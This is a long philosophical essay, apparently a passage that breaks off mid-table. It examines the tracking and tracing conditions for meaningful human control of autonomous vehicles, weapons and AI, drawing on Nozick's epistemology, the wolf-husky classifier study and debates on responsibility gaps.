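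At the end of the lane, a human driver may have to take over. The driver has to know that the vehicle cannot cope with cyclists, notice that the lane is ending and be willing to act. Designers should therefore find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do what the design requires, and use training and licensing to fill the gaps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven introduce training and licensing with a different example, a car with assisted cruise control, but both would be needed here. New liability rules would not be enough, because they could settle who pays for a collision without making the driver better at preventing one.

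Institutions can also decide where the vehicle may go while its abilities are uncertain. The white paper describes "special zones" in several Japanese cities, where developers may test robots among the public once laboratory tests have shown them to be safe. The zones have warning signs, information about the robots for people who enter, and possibly special insurance.

Decisions at one level change what is needed at the others. If a wall encloses the whole route and there is no driver, driver training becomes pointless, but safety depends heavily on whoever maintains the wall. If the software improves and the city opens the lane to bicycles, any remaining software faults become dangerous again. Santoni de Sio similarly argued, in response to a Dutch ministry paper that separated vehicle behaviour, traffic regulation and the wider effects on society, that policy-makers should study these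 together, not one after the other.

A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 involved machine, surroundings and institutions. Abbink and colleagues recount that an Uber test vehicle on a public road did not brake in time for a pedestrian, and its operator did not intervene. The legal process found only the operator liable. But the National Transportation Safety Board named the company's inadequate safety culture as a key cause, and Abbink and colleagues think the Arizona regulator arguably shares responsibility. Someone who asked only about direct control would have found an inattentive operator and might not have gone on to examine the company or the regulator.

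### Necessary conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, which they call tracking, and its behaviour must lead back to someone who understands it and answers for it, which they call tracing. They don't claim that the conditions are jointly sufficient, so a system that meets both might still lack something that a fuller theory would require.

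This matters for anyone who wants to certify machines. If the two conditions are only necessary, an inspector can use them to reject the vehicle that drives blindly among cyclists, but not to prove that the vehicle in its separate lane is under control. Santoni de Sio seemed more permissive in the earlier white paper, where he wrote that a person "may be in control" of what an autonomous system does provided that it belongs to a larger system guided by that person's reasons. Even in 2018, he and van den Hoven sometimes reasoned as though meeting both conditions were enough. They argued that when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war to carry out an unlawful attack, the weapon meets both conditions. They concluded from this case that a system can be under meaningful human control while behaving wrongly.

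The commander's case supports a different claim, that control is not enough to make a system good. People can be in full control of a machine and use it for a crime. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable. This makes sense for assigning responsibility, since the commander is plainly to blame. It fits less well with the aim of keeping risks acceptable, because the people under attack gain little from someone being in control.

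Whether a system meets the conditions also depends on which reasons, and whose, count as "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people who accept their conditions may disagree about this, and therefore about whether a particular system meets them. For example, a cycling association and a car manufacturer could both apply the theory correctly to the same separate lane and reach opposite conclusions.

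### Other purposes and other meanings

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, thinks that the debate should have started with what the control is for. Writers seldom ask this, and instead ask who should exercise control and when. She lists five purposes and argues that they call for different institutions.

| Purpose | Where the human belongs |
|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever evidence shows that a person reduces errors |
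| Responsibility and accountability | At any of several points, if the assignment is clear |
| Morality and dignity | At the last step before the harm, on most accounts of dignity |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Partly among the people affected, who must be able to challenge decisions |
| Institutional stability | Wherever a human presence creates trust, even if the control is only apparent |

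The whole-system account serves some of these purposes much better than others, and it fits responsibility best. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) says that "meaningful human control" specifies the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps. The account can also help with safety, since a separate lane may prevent more deaths than a tired supervisor.

The whole-system account does little for dignity if, as the Holy See holds, letting a machine decide over life and death is wrong in principle. That view calls for direct control, and showing that responsibility does not require direct control does not refute it. The account also conflicts with institutional stability. Davidovic suggests that a human back-up in an automated vehicle might be worth having because pedestrians trust it, even if it makes no measurable difference to safety. On the whole-system account,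 such a person may add nothing to control.

There is some disagreement even about responsibility. Davidovic says that control might be assigned arbitrarily for this purpose, as long as the assignment is clear. Abbink and colleagues reply, in effect, that the law cannot declare someone to be in control merely to have a person to hold accountable, and that the person must be in control by some independent standard. Their positions are closer than they seem, because Davidovic also wants the responsible person to know enough to form a justified belief about the system.

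The phrase "meaningful human control" can be read in several ways. "Meaningful" may describe the control, or it may describe the human, who might need medical training to oversee a program that reads X-rays. It may also refer to meaningful matters that people should keep under their own control. "Human" may indicate who has control or what the control is like. If it means what the control is like, a machine could itself supply the "human" control by responding to moral reasons as a person would.

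Some critics think that the tracking condition permits this, since it can hold with no person involved in a particular decision. Taken alone, it might. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require someone who understands the system and answers for it, so a machine with excellent moral judgement but no such person would fail. They say less about matters that people should not delegate at all. An employer could build a hiring program that responds faithfully to the employer's reasons, understand it well and accept responsibility for every result. Someone might still object that machines should not judge what makes a good candidate. The two conditions do not address that objection directly, although one could try to account for it when choosing which reasons are relevant.

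Institutions are the least specified part of the account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control requires a suitable system of social and legal rules, and they give training, licensing and liability as examples. They do not say which body should monitor the system once it is in use, what that body should inspect or who may order changes. They presented their paper as a foundation for later work, so they could reasonably leave out regulatory detail. But governance is harder to postpone here than in a theory of direct control, because their definition includes institutions in the system that is supposed to be under control.

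Without those details it is also hard to say where the system ends. Suppose a city council lets cyclists use the separate lane, and a vehicle hits and kills one. If the council is part of the system, control failed within the system, and the council may have to answer for the death. If the council is outside it, the council's decision was a change in circumstances that the manufacturer should perhaps have foreseen.

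## Tracking: whether the system responds to human reasons

The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this requirement no matter how many layers of software and machinery separate a person from the final effects, some of which may be lethal. A system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would change its behavior. A system that would do the same thing whatever reasons people had fails the condition, even if it is efficient and happens to serve a worthy goal.

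The condition concerns what the system would do in situations that may never arise, so a good record is not enough. A weapon might spare civilians for a year only because none came near it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain the condition with an idea from the theory of knowledge.

### Nozick's conditionals

Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* repeats a counterexample from Bertrand Russell, in which someone looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. Her belief about the time is true, and she has no reason to doubt the clock, but she doesn't know what time it is because she is right only by luck.

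Nozick (1981) observed in *Philosophical Explanations* that intermediate links connect a belief to the fact believed, and that these links could produce the belief without the fact. He proposed that a person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

Philosophers call condition 3 sensitivity and condition 4 adherence. Together they replace justification in the traditional definition of knowledge. Suppose the clock stopped at one and the person looks at it at one o'clock. If it were half past one, the clock would still show one and she would still believe it was one o'clock, so her belief is not sensitive.

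The two conditionals are subjunctive, meaning they concern what would happen if things were different. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts them with the material implication of elementary logic. A material "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the sensitivity conditional were read this way, every true belief would satisfy it. At one o'clock, "it is not one o'clock" is false, so the conditional would be true and the stopped clock would pass the sensitivity test.

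According to an influential analysis by the philosopher David Lewis, the subjunctive conditional "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in the possible worlds (ways things could have been) that most resemble the actual one among those where A is true. On this reading, adherence (condition 4) would add nothing to conditions 1 and 2, because when P is true, the world that most resembles the actual one is the actual world itself. Nozick therefore also considers nearby worlds in which P is true but other details differ, such as the light in the room.

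### Facts and reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the two conditionals to a soldier who uses a method, such as a sensor with software, to find out whether children are at a target. The method would not report children if none were there, and it would report them if they were.

A method that fails the first test, sensitivity, raises false alarms, and one that fails the second misses children. If the method instead reports whether the area is clear, missing a child is a failure of the first test and a false alarm is a failure of the second. A designer therefore has to satisfy both tests.

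The tracking condition requires a system to detect the facts, and also to track the moral reasons of the relevant people and act on them. A weapon that detected every child in the area and fired anyway would not meet it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine that the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, who could in principle be legitimate targets. The soldier's reasons would then be different, and the system should behave differently too.

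This example changes the facts and the reasons together, so it cannot show which of them the system responds to. A clearer test would change only the reasons. Suppose the same armed men stand in the same place, but a ceasefire has begun. The commander now has a decisive reason not to fire, although nothing that the weapon's camera can detect has changed. A weapon that she cannot contact and that has no time limit would still attack, because it tracks armed men and not her reasons. A timer that disarmed the weapon when the ceasefire began would help, even though a timer has no moral understanding, so the tracking condition can hold without any such understanding in the machine.

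Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mainly because of sceptical scenarios. If knowledge required sensitivity, someone with hands could know that she has hands but not that she isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon, because a victim would also believe she wasn't one. This is not a serious objection to tracking, since an account of control needs a useful property of devices, not a definition of knowledge. But engineers face a practical version of the problem. A camera system may track pedestrians well and still be unable to detect that somebody is feeding it false images, so it needs separate protection against this.

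### Wolves, huskies and snow

A system can give mostly correct answers and still fail to track human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and sorted new ones without a mistake, but was detecting snow in the background. In the original experiment, reported in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made the classifier bad on purpose by picking 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

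An image classifier can score well even if it detects only snow. Suppose a test set contains 100 wolves, 90 of them in snow, and 100 huskies, 10 of them in snow. A classifier that labels every animal in snow a wolf and every other animal a husky would be right 90% of the time.

| Photographs (invented numbers) | Number | Label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves in snow | 90 | Wolf | 90 |
| Wolves without snow | 10 | Husky | 0 |
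| Huskies in snow | 10 | Wolf | 0 |
| Huskies without snow | 90 | Husky | 90 |

The snow detector labels 180 of 200 photographs correctly (90%), but it mislabels every husky in snow. It also fails to track in the cases it gets right. If a husky replaced one of the correctly labelled wolves, the snow would still be there and the label would still be "wolf".

Another classifier might rely on the animals themselves and also score 90%, making 20 mistakes on blurred photographs. If every animal stood in snow, the snow detector would label all 200 of them wolves and score 50%, while the other classifier would presumably do about as well as before. The sensor-fused shell that Article 36 described has a weakness like the snow detector's, since it responds to engine heat, which both school buses and combat vehicles give off.

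Ribeiro and colleagues measured a drop of this kind in a program that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. They trained it on postings from online discussion groups, in which author names and header lines revealed the subject. It scored 94.0% on other postings from the same collection but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. A second version, trained after people had removed many of these clues, scored 88.6% on the postings and 69.0% on the web pages. Choosing between the two by their scores on the postings would therefore have favored the version that did worse on the web pages.

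Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the wolf classifier to give the right answer in "a great variety of possible worlds", whether the background is snow or green vegetation. This is stricter than Nozick's sensitivity condition, which covers only the worlds most similar to the actual one. If huskies hardly ever went out in snow, the most similar world with a husky might be one where the photo was taken in a garden without snow. The snow detector would then answer "husky" and meet Nozick's condition.

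Saul Kripke raised a similar difficulty for Nozick's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A man drives through a county full of fake barn fronts and looks at the only real barn. Intuitively, he does not know that it is a barn, because he could so easily have been looking at a fake. But if nobody could have put up a fake on that spot, then without the barn he would not have believed there was one there, so his belief is sensitive. An inspector who relied on the situations most similar to the actual one could pass a bad system for the same reason. She needs a list of the situations in which the system has to respond correctly, and somebody has to decide which situations to include.

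Inspectors also need to see what the system's answers depend on. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten of the wolf classifier's predictions, eight of them correct, and then showed the same images with explanations that marked the parts each prediction depended on. The number of students who trusted the classifier to work well in the real world fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as something it might be using rose from 12 to 25. The sample was small, and seeing the images a second time may account for some of the change.

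Such explanations come from altering parts of an image and observing whether the output changes, which directly tests what the system would do if things were different. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that replacing a snowy patch with its average colour produces an off-white patch that still resembles snow, so the test may misjudge how much the snow matters. *LIMEtree* questions the conclusion about snow for this reason. The classifier's behaviour on the 60 further photographs is separate evidence that it was detecting snow or something close to it. Still, anyone who tests whether a system tracks a fact has to check that the test removes that fact.

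### How much reliability is enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that probabilistic systems can track human reasons, and say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. A healthcare robot, for example, should respond to signs of distress more reliably than a robot in a shop. They do not give a figure for any threshold or a procedure for setting one.

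Their starting point, Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control, offers little help in setting a threshold for machines. As Veluwenkamp (2022) presents that theory, the mechanism behind an action must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances, but need only lead her to act on them in some. This low threshold makes sense for blame, because someone who ignores most good reasons can still be responsible for what she does. But a car that recognised pedestrians in many circumstances and braked in only some of them would be dangerous. The threshold for machines has to come mainly from the other purpose of meaningful human control, keeping risks acceptable.

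An average score is a poor basis for such a threshold, since the snow detector scores 90% overall but 0% on huskies in snow. A minimum score for each kind of situation would be more informative. It also matters where the system is used. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weapon recognises every combatant and mistakes only 1% of civilians for combatants. In a town with 1,000 civilians and 10 combatants, it would mark 20 people as targets, half of them civilians. At a military airfield with no civilians, it would mark no civilians as targets. A regulator who knew only that the weapon was "99% accurate" would know very little about the danger in the town.

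A less accurate system can track better than a more accurate one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank contains. For a crew that knows about the error, the gauge tracks the fuel level, because they can correct each reading. It does not track the level for a new crew that hasn't been told. The gauge would fail a test that required 90% correct answers, because it is never exactly right, while the snow detector would pass. Users who know about the snow detector's fault cannot correct its output in the same way, because its label contains no information about the animal beyond what the snow already provides.

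### The commander's unlawful attack

A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is a hard case for the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the weapon does not respond to some important moral reasons or to many relevant features of its surroundings. They still hold that the weapon meets the condition, because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are wrong, and to the features she wants it to respond to.

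This verdict fits badly with a condition about relevant moral reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the condition is not morally neutral, because deciding which reasons are relevant means deciding which norms and values the system should follow. The lives of civilians are surely relevant to an attack, and the weapon does not respond to them. If the commander's aims determine which reasons are relevant, the weapon satisfies the condition, but then the condition is morally neutral after all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think an automated car may have to disregard its driver's unusual interpretation of the traffic rules, yet they let the weapon satisfy the condition by serving a commander who disregards the law of war.

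Their verdict has another odd consequence. Two commanders might use the same weapon in the same town. One wants to spare civilians and wrongly believes that the weapon can do so. The other knows that it can't and doesn't care. The weapon fails to track the first commander's reasons but tracks the second's, so a commander could bring a weapon closer to meaningful human control by caring less about whether it kills civilians.

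A requirement that is supposed to keep risks acceptable should not be easier to meet for people with worse goals, even though control in the everyday sense can work that way. Someone who wants to break any window in a house can do it with a brick, while someone who wants to break one particular pane may not be able to aim well enough.

It seems better to say that the weapon is not under meaningful human control and that the commander is to blame anyway. She knew what was likely to happen and chose it, like a driver who speeds through a town knowing that her brakes don't work. This answer means that a person can sometimes be responsible for what a system does even though the system fails the tracking condition, which weakens the connection between control and responsibility. The weaker connection seems acceptable because people would still need control to keep risks down, and those who knowingly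 went without it could not use its absence as an excuse.

### Motivating and normative reasons

Part of the trouble with the commander comes from an ambiguity in the word "reason". Veluwenkamp distinguishes motivating reasons, for which people act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action whether or not anyone acts on them. On the views he follows, a motivating reason is a mental state that combines a belief with a desire, and a normative reason is a fact. His example is Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason. Besides getting the facts wrong, as Alida does, people can be wrong about what the facts give them reason to do.

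Writers who tried to turn the tracking condition into design requirements mostly took "reasons" to mean motivating reasons or something close to them. Veluwenkamp quotes a 2018 paper on convoys of automated lorries. In that paper, any factor that can motivate and explain behaviour counts as a reason, such as an intention or a plan. He finds the same tendency in a later proposal to order reasons by their distance from the action.

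Veluwenkamp considers this a mistake, because the tracking condition gets much of its appeal from theories of individual responsibility, and those theories have to be about normative reasons. He gives the example of a drug addict who has an irresistible desire for a high and believes that the drug will produce one. Her behaviour responds to these motivating reasons, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to her reasons for stopping, such as a better life and more friends. A hypnotised person also acts on beliefs and desires. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, neither would have an excuse.

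The normative reading also gives better results in ordinary cases. Suppose a driver believes the street is empty and keeps accelerating as a child steps into the road. A car that tracked only her intention would drive on, while one that tracked her normative reasons would brake, and she would presumably be glad. It's harder to know what the car should do when the driver has seen everything and disagrees with the designers about what she has reason to do. Engineers and lawmakers have to judge for themselves which facts count as reasons, and their judgement may be no better than hers.

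On the normative reading, the indiscriminate weapon does not track the commander's reasons, because she has a reason not to attack civilians regardless of what she wants. The few philosophers who would disagree are reason internalists, who hold that a person's normative reasons always depend on her motivations. Veluwenkamp notes that some internalists avoid the view's unwelcome consequences by claiming that everyone would have the same motivations under ideal conditions, while others could accept that a thoroughly bad person has no reason to be moral. Only the second group could say that the weapon tracks the commander's normative reasons.

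### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

The normative reading makes it harder to say whose control the system is under. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it essentially involves the person who has it. A woman who has reason to visit someone because that person is *her* mother has an agent-relative reason. If the visit matters only because it would produce happiness, her reason is agent-neutral, and anyone who could produce that happiness shares it. Classical utilitarians, who think people should always do what produces the most happiness, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

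Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell people who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in identifying that person.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this part, because no set of reasons belongs to the operator and not to the designer.
4. So the account is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

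In support of the first step, he imagines defining meaningful human control as a system always choosing the option with the fewest casualties. This goal is lofty, but if the system killed someone unjustly, nobody could tell from the definition who was responsible. For the second step, he cites the paper on lorry convoys, according to which drivers are fully responsible to the extent that a vehicle fully responds to their intentions.

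The problem probably affects non-utilitarians too. Someone who believes in many agent-relative reasons can still think that the driver, the engineer and the road authority all have the same reason to stop a car from hitting a child. If the car brakes for the child, its behaviour fits all of their reasons equally well, so it doesn't show which of them is in control.

The second step is easier to reject. The 2018 definition of tracking leaves open whose reasons count, and only the separate tracing condition requires a particular person to answer for the system. In Veluwenkamp's own solution, tracking would establish only whether a system responds to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and tracing would settle who is responsible. He considers two alternatives less plausible. Defenders of the account could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but on many moral theories they are. Or they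 could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, and give up the support of the theories of responsibility.

His solution strengthens the criticism that a machine could meet the tracking condition with no person involved. If the relevant reasons are facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, the human part of meaningful human control has to come almost entirely from tracing.

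### Reasons that come with a role

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to keep tracking connected to a particular person. They accept that a system should track normative reasons, but argue that reasons attached to a role belong to the person who holds it. Their example is the head of a research group who leaves her correspondence to an AI agent. She has a reason to keep unpublished work confidential because she belongs to an institution that requires it, and a reason to make time for certain students because she supervises them. Although confidentiality may ultimately rest on considerations that apply to everyone, it enters her instructions to the agent through her role, which makes it agent-relative "by construction".

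The reply suits armies and professions, where rules already specify who is responsible for what. It also leads to a sensible conclusion about the unlawful attack. If a commander's role includes distinguishing civilians from combatants, a weapon that cannot do so fails to track her reasons *as a commander*, whatever she personally wants. This works only if the law of war defines the role, because in an army that expected its officers to ignore civilian deaths, the expectations attached to the role would be part of the problem.

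A utilitarian might object that everyone has the same reason to want the students supervised well, and that the head of the group has merely been assigned this share of a common task. The objection has limited force, because a clear division of labour may be all that people need to know whom to hold responsible. But then the role identifies the responsible person, and tracking adds little. Anyone who knows that she supervises the students already knows whom to approach if the agent keeps turning them away. Baum and colleagues may therefore be closer to Veluwenkamp's solution than they intend, since roles identify the responsible person in their account, as tracing does in his.

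Roles also overlap. The safety driver in an automated car and the engineer who designed its brakes both have a duty to protect cyclists, and a car that brakes for a cyclist serves both duties. A system's behaviour can indicate whose reasons it tracks only where the roles call for different actions. In a hospital, for example, a privacy officer has reason to restrict access to a patient's records, while the doctor treating the patient has reason to want quick access. An inspector could change each person's reasons in turn to find out which person's reasons the records system responds to.

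Baum and colleagues concede that their reply limits the account to cases where someone holds a role and the system tracks the reasons that come with that role. This covers many cases, including most military and medical ones. But a programmer who publishes an autonomous program for strangers to download may have no settled role towards the people it affects, and the strangers who run it may not have one either.

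## Tracing: whether someone understands the system and answers for it

The tracing condition takes its name from an idea in the theory of responsibility. A drunk driver who causes an accident may be too impaired at that moment to meet the ordinary conditions for responsibility. People blame him anyway, because he chose to drink while he was still sober, knowing that he would drive and could cause an accident. His responsibility traces back to that choice. Tracing can also excuse a driver if someone secretly drugged his tea or tampered with his brakes, because responsibility then traces back to that person.

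Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory of guidance control underlies the account, mainly apply tracing to one person at two different times. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to autonomous machines. Because several people shape what such a machine does, tracing may lead from its operator to someone else. It may also pass through intelligent devices.

Extending tracing to several people has a precedent outside technology. In a well-known philosophical example, a captain tells Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot and threatens to have all the prisoners shot if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that responsibility for the death leads back to the captain, who left Jim with only tragic choices. The designer of a machine can be in a similar position, though without the malice, because she decides which options its operator will have.

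### The pilot's duty to check

Modern airliners carry collision avoidance systems, which coordinate with nearby aircraft and steer the plane out of danger. In a split-second emergency, the pilot is supposed to defer to the system. He can override it, and airlines have policies on when he should, such as when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding her own system.

Van den Hoven argued in 1998 that a pilot's responsibility begins before he takes off. He has to check, or have someone else check, that his working environment will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he skips a check he could have made and later finds himself locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the skipped check, as a drunk driver's traces back to his decision to drink. Van den Hoven calls the duty to check a meta-task responsibility because its purpose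 is to ensure that the pilot can carry out another task, avoiding collisions.

No pilot can inspect a whole aircraft, so he relies on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff. If he made every check that could be expected of him and the system still failed him, responsibility may trace back to one of these people, who had a duty to keep him able to do his job. Designers also have a duty to build the system so that users can find out, without undue difficulty, whether it will let them do what they ought to do. A manufacturer that kept the limits of the override secret would violate this duty even if the system had never caused an accident.

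### Why one person must understand both things

As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state it, the tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system who:

- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them, such as blame, because of the system's effects and their own role.

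In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) summarise this as a need for both moral and technical understanding. In their example, someone who supervises an automated vehicle without understanding the traffic rules does not qualify, presumably even if she knows everything about the vehicle's sensors.

Part (a) can be demanding. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular area, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could take over its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who repeat his list, doubt that commanders can assess all this just because official procedures require it.

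Part (b) may also be hard to meet, though it looks easier. Several writers have argued that people who depend on computers for their decisions feel less responsible for the consequences. A commander may be legally obliged to take responsibility for a weapon without regarding what it does as her own doing.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it. If the weapon kills civilians, even though nobody intended to misuse it, the commanders can plead ignorance and the programmers can say that they didn't decide to use it. Santoni de Sio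 and van den Hoven conclude that this is a responsibility gap.

Their conclusion depends on what "in a position to understand" means. On a loose reading, both groups are in a position to understand what they are missing, because the programmers could presumably work out that others would blame them for keeping quiet about a known defect, and the commanders could take a course. The condition then holds and there is no gap. A strict reading requires someone to actually understand both things, which makes the words "in a position to" redundant. An intermediate reading seems best, where a person is in a position to understand something if she has the information, training and time to do so and her role gives her reason to use them. The commanders then don't meet the condition because nobody trained them, and the programmers don't meet it if the army has told them that the weapon's use is not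 their concern.

### Prevention as well as blame

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing is "much more" than a way to find someone to blame after an accident. They want there always to be people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. Someone who knows what a weapon may do and that she will have to answer for it has both the information and the motive to intervene early.

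However, the condition as they formulate it mentions neither motivation nor power. A test engineer might meet it by understanding a weapon thoroughly and expecting to be blamed for its failures, yet be able to prevent very little because she has no authority to delay its release. A later version in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) partly repairs this by also requiring that the person have the capacity to live up to her role as someone who answers for the system, and that there be such a person for each of the system's relevant actions. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, cites a fuller list of what effective oversight requires: causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. If tracing is supposed to prevent harm, it has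 to require that the person have some such power.

### Consequences that nobody could foresee

The philosopher Manuel Vargas observed that nearly all sides in the free will debate appeal to tracing "with equal enthusiasm", but he argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that it explains less than they think. Responsibility requires knowledge as well as control. The drunk driver is a convenient example because everyone knows what drinking and driving can lead to, but other failings stem from choices whose consequences the person could not reasonably have foreseen. In those cases, there may be no earlier moment at which she met the conditions for responsibility, even if people feel sure that she is responsible now.

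Such cases should be common with machines, because years can pass between a design decision and its effects. Suppose an engineer trains software to detect adults in warehouses. Another company later installs it in a delivery robot, which fails to detect a child on the pavement. The engineer chose freely and knew her software well, but she had no reason to think about children.

The tracing condition avoids part of this problem because people can apply it before anything has gone wrong. A theorist of responsibility who finds no suitable earlier moment has to give up either the theory or the conviction that someone is to blame. But if nobody can foresee how the robot will behave around children, a regulator can conclude that it is not under meaningful human control and keep it off the pavement. The condition also depends less on tracing than its name suggests. It requires a person with the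 right understanding, not an earlier wrong like the choice for which people blame the driver. This requirement comes mostly from Fischer and Ravizza's idea that people must own the mechanisms they act from.

Vargas's problem comes back when we ask how precisely a person must foresee a system's effects. Anyone who releases software knows that it may fail somehow, and if that were enough, nearly every system would pass. Hardly any complex machine would pass if somebody had to foresee the particular failure, which is roughly the standard that led Matthias to his responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for knowledge of the system's capabilities and "possible effects", which most naturally means the kinds of harm it may do and the conditions that make them likely.

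Learning systems make even this difficult, for the reasons Matthias gave. If understanding a system meant being able to explain each of its decisions, perhaps nobody would understand a large neural network.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that less understanding can be enough, because people who know that a system is opaque and unpredictable may be culpable for using it anyway. Their examples are a trained commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians, and a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They consider the case against technology developers more controversial, since developers have less power over such decisions. They conclude that explainable AI is not always necessary for closing responsibility gaps. It isn't sufficient either, because an explanation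 may be available only after the accident and only to a few specialists.

This answers Matthias's worry about blame better than the worry about risk. A commander who knows only that her weapon is unpredictable can avoid harm by leaving it in storage or using it only where it can do little damage. If she uses it in a town, the tracing condition may well hold, because she understands that it could kill civilians and that others would blame her. The weapon is still dangerous, and it is the tracking condition that rules it out.

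The pilot's check relies on the collision avoidance system behaving in the air as it did during inspection, and a system that keeps learning may not. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that systems able to reprogram themselves may be incompatible with meaningful human control, because the changes may not demonstrably track the reasons of designers, regulators and users. A company that wants to keep such a system has to repeat its checks as the system changes, or stop it from learning between checks.

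### Many hands and one informed person

The "problem of many hands" is older than AI. It arises when so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it may be impossible to blame any of them fairly for the result. Automated driving adds more contributors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list a driver, a manufacturer, suppliers of software and machine learning, other drivers whose data the system uses, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

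Longo describes how responsibility can move along such a chain through excuses that might all be true. The designers say they built only an early framework, and the data scientists say they merely selected the best metrics. Quality assurance says it found that the system met all requirements. Management says it relied on expert advice, lawmakers point to the certification, and the operators say the system acted autonomously.

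Requiring one informed person partly solves this problem, because an organisation can no longer divide knowledge so that nobody has an overall view. But a company could appoint one "responsible person", brief her thoroughly and let everyone else stop worrying. She would be like the operator who takes the blame in a moral crumple zone, only better informed. One informed person is a minimum, however, because the condition says "at least one" and the pilot's case shows that the others keep duties of their own.

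Even this minimum may seem too demanding for a large system, since no individual can master the sensors, software, maps and law behind an automated car. Longo's version of the condition accepts a responsible "human or institution". An institution can know more than any of its members, but then the weapon whose knowledge and responsibility were divided between programmers and commanders would also meet the condition, because the army as a whole knew the weapon's limits and accepted responsibility for its use. An institutional version would need a body that brings both kinds of knowledge together, such as a review board that hears from the programmers and can refuse to deploy the weapon.

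Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose "shared responsibilization" for opaque medical systems. Sharing responsibility makes sense where a doctor, a hospital and a manufacturer each control something different, but each may assume that another has done the checking.

The requirement is more reasonable if the one person needs only an overview. A chief engineer can rely on reports from specialists, as the pilot relies on mechanics, if she has good reason to trust them and can ask further questions.

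Longo objects more generally that accounts of responsibility based on control presuppose an agent who can always intervene knowingly, deliberately and with full awareness of the situation. Following the philosopher Maureen Sie, Longo proposes a more modest standard. On this standard, people need to be generally able to recognise and respond to relevant reasons within their roles, and to answer for their conduct over time through praise, blame, correction and reviews. The objection applies to theories of direct control more than to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who don't require the informed person to intervene in each action. But reviews over time are a useful addition, because their condition includes no way to find out that the informed person's understanding was wrong.

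### Four responsibility gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is really at least four connected problems. Matthias described only the gap in culpability.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What tracing requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame for a wrong | An avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | People with a fair capacity to avoid the wrong |
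| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to others | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis made with AI | A doctor who understands the system and her part in the decision |
| Public accountability | An official who can justify a decision to the public | An agency that relies on a private company's software | Officials who can and will explain the decision |
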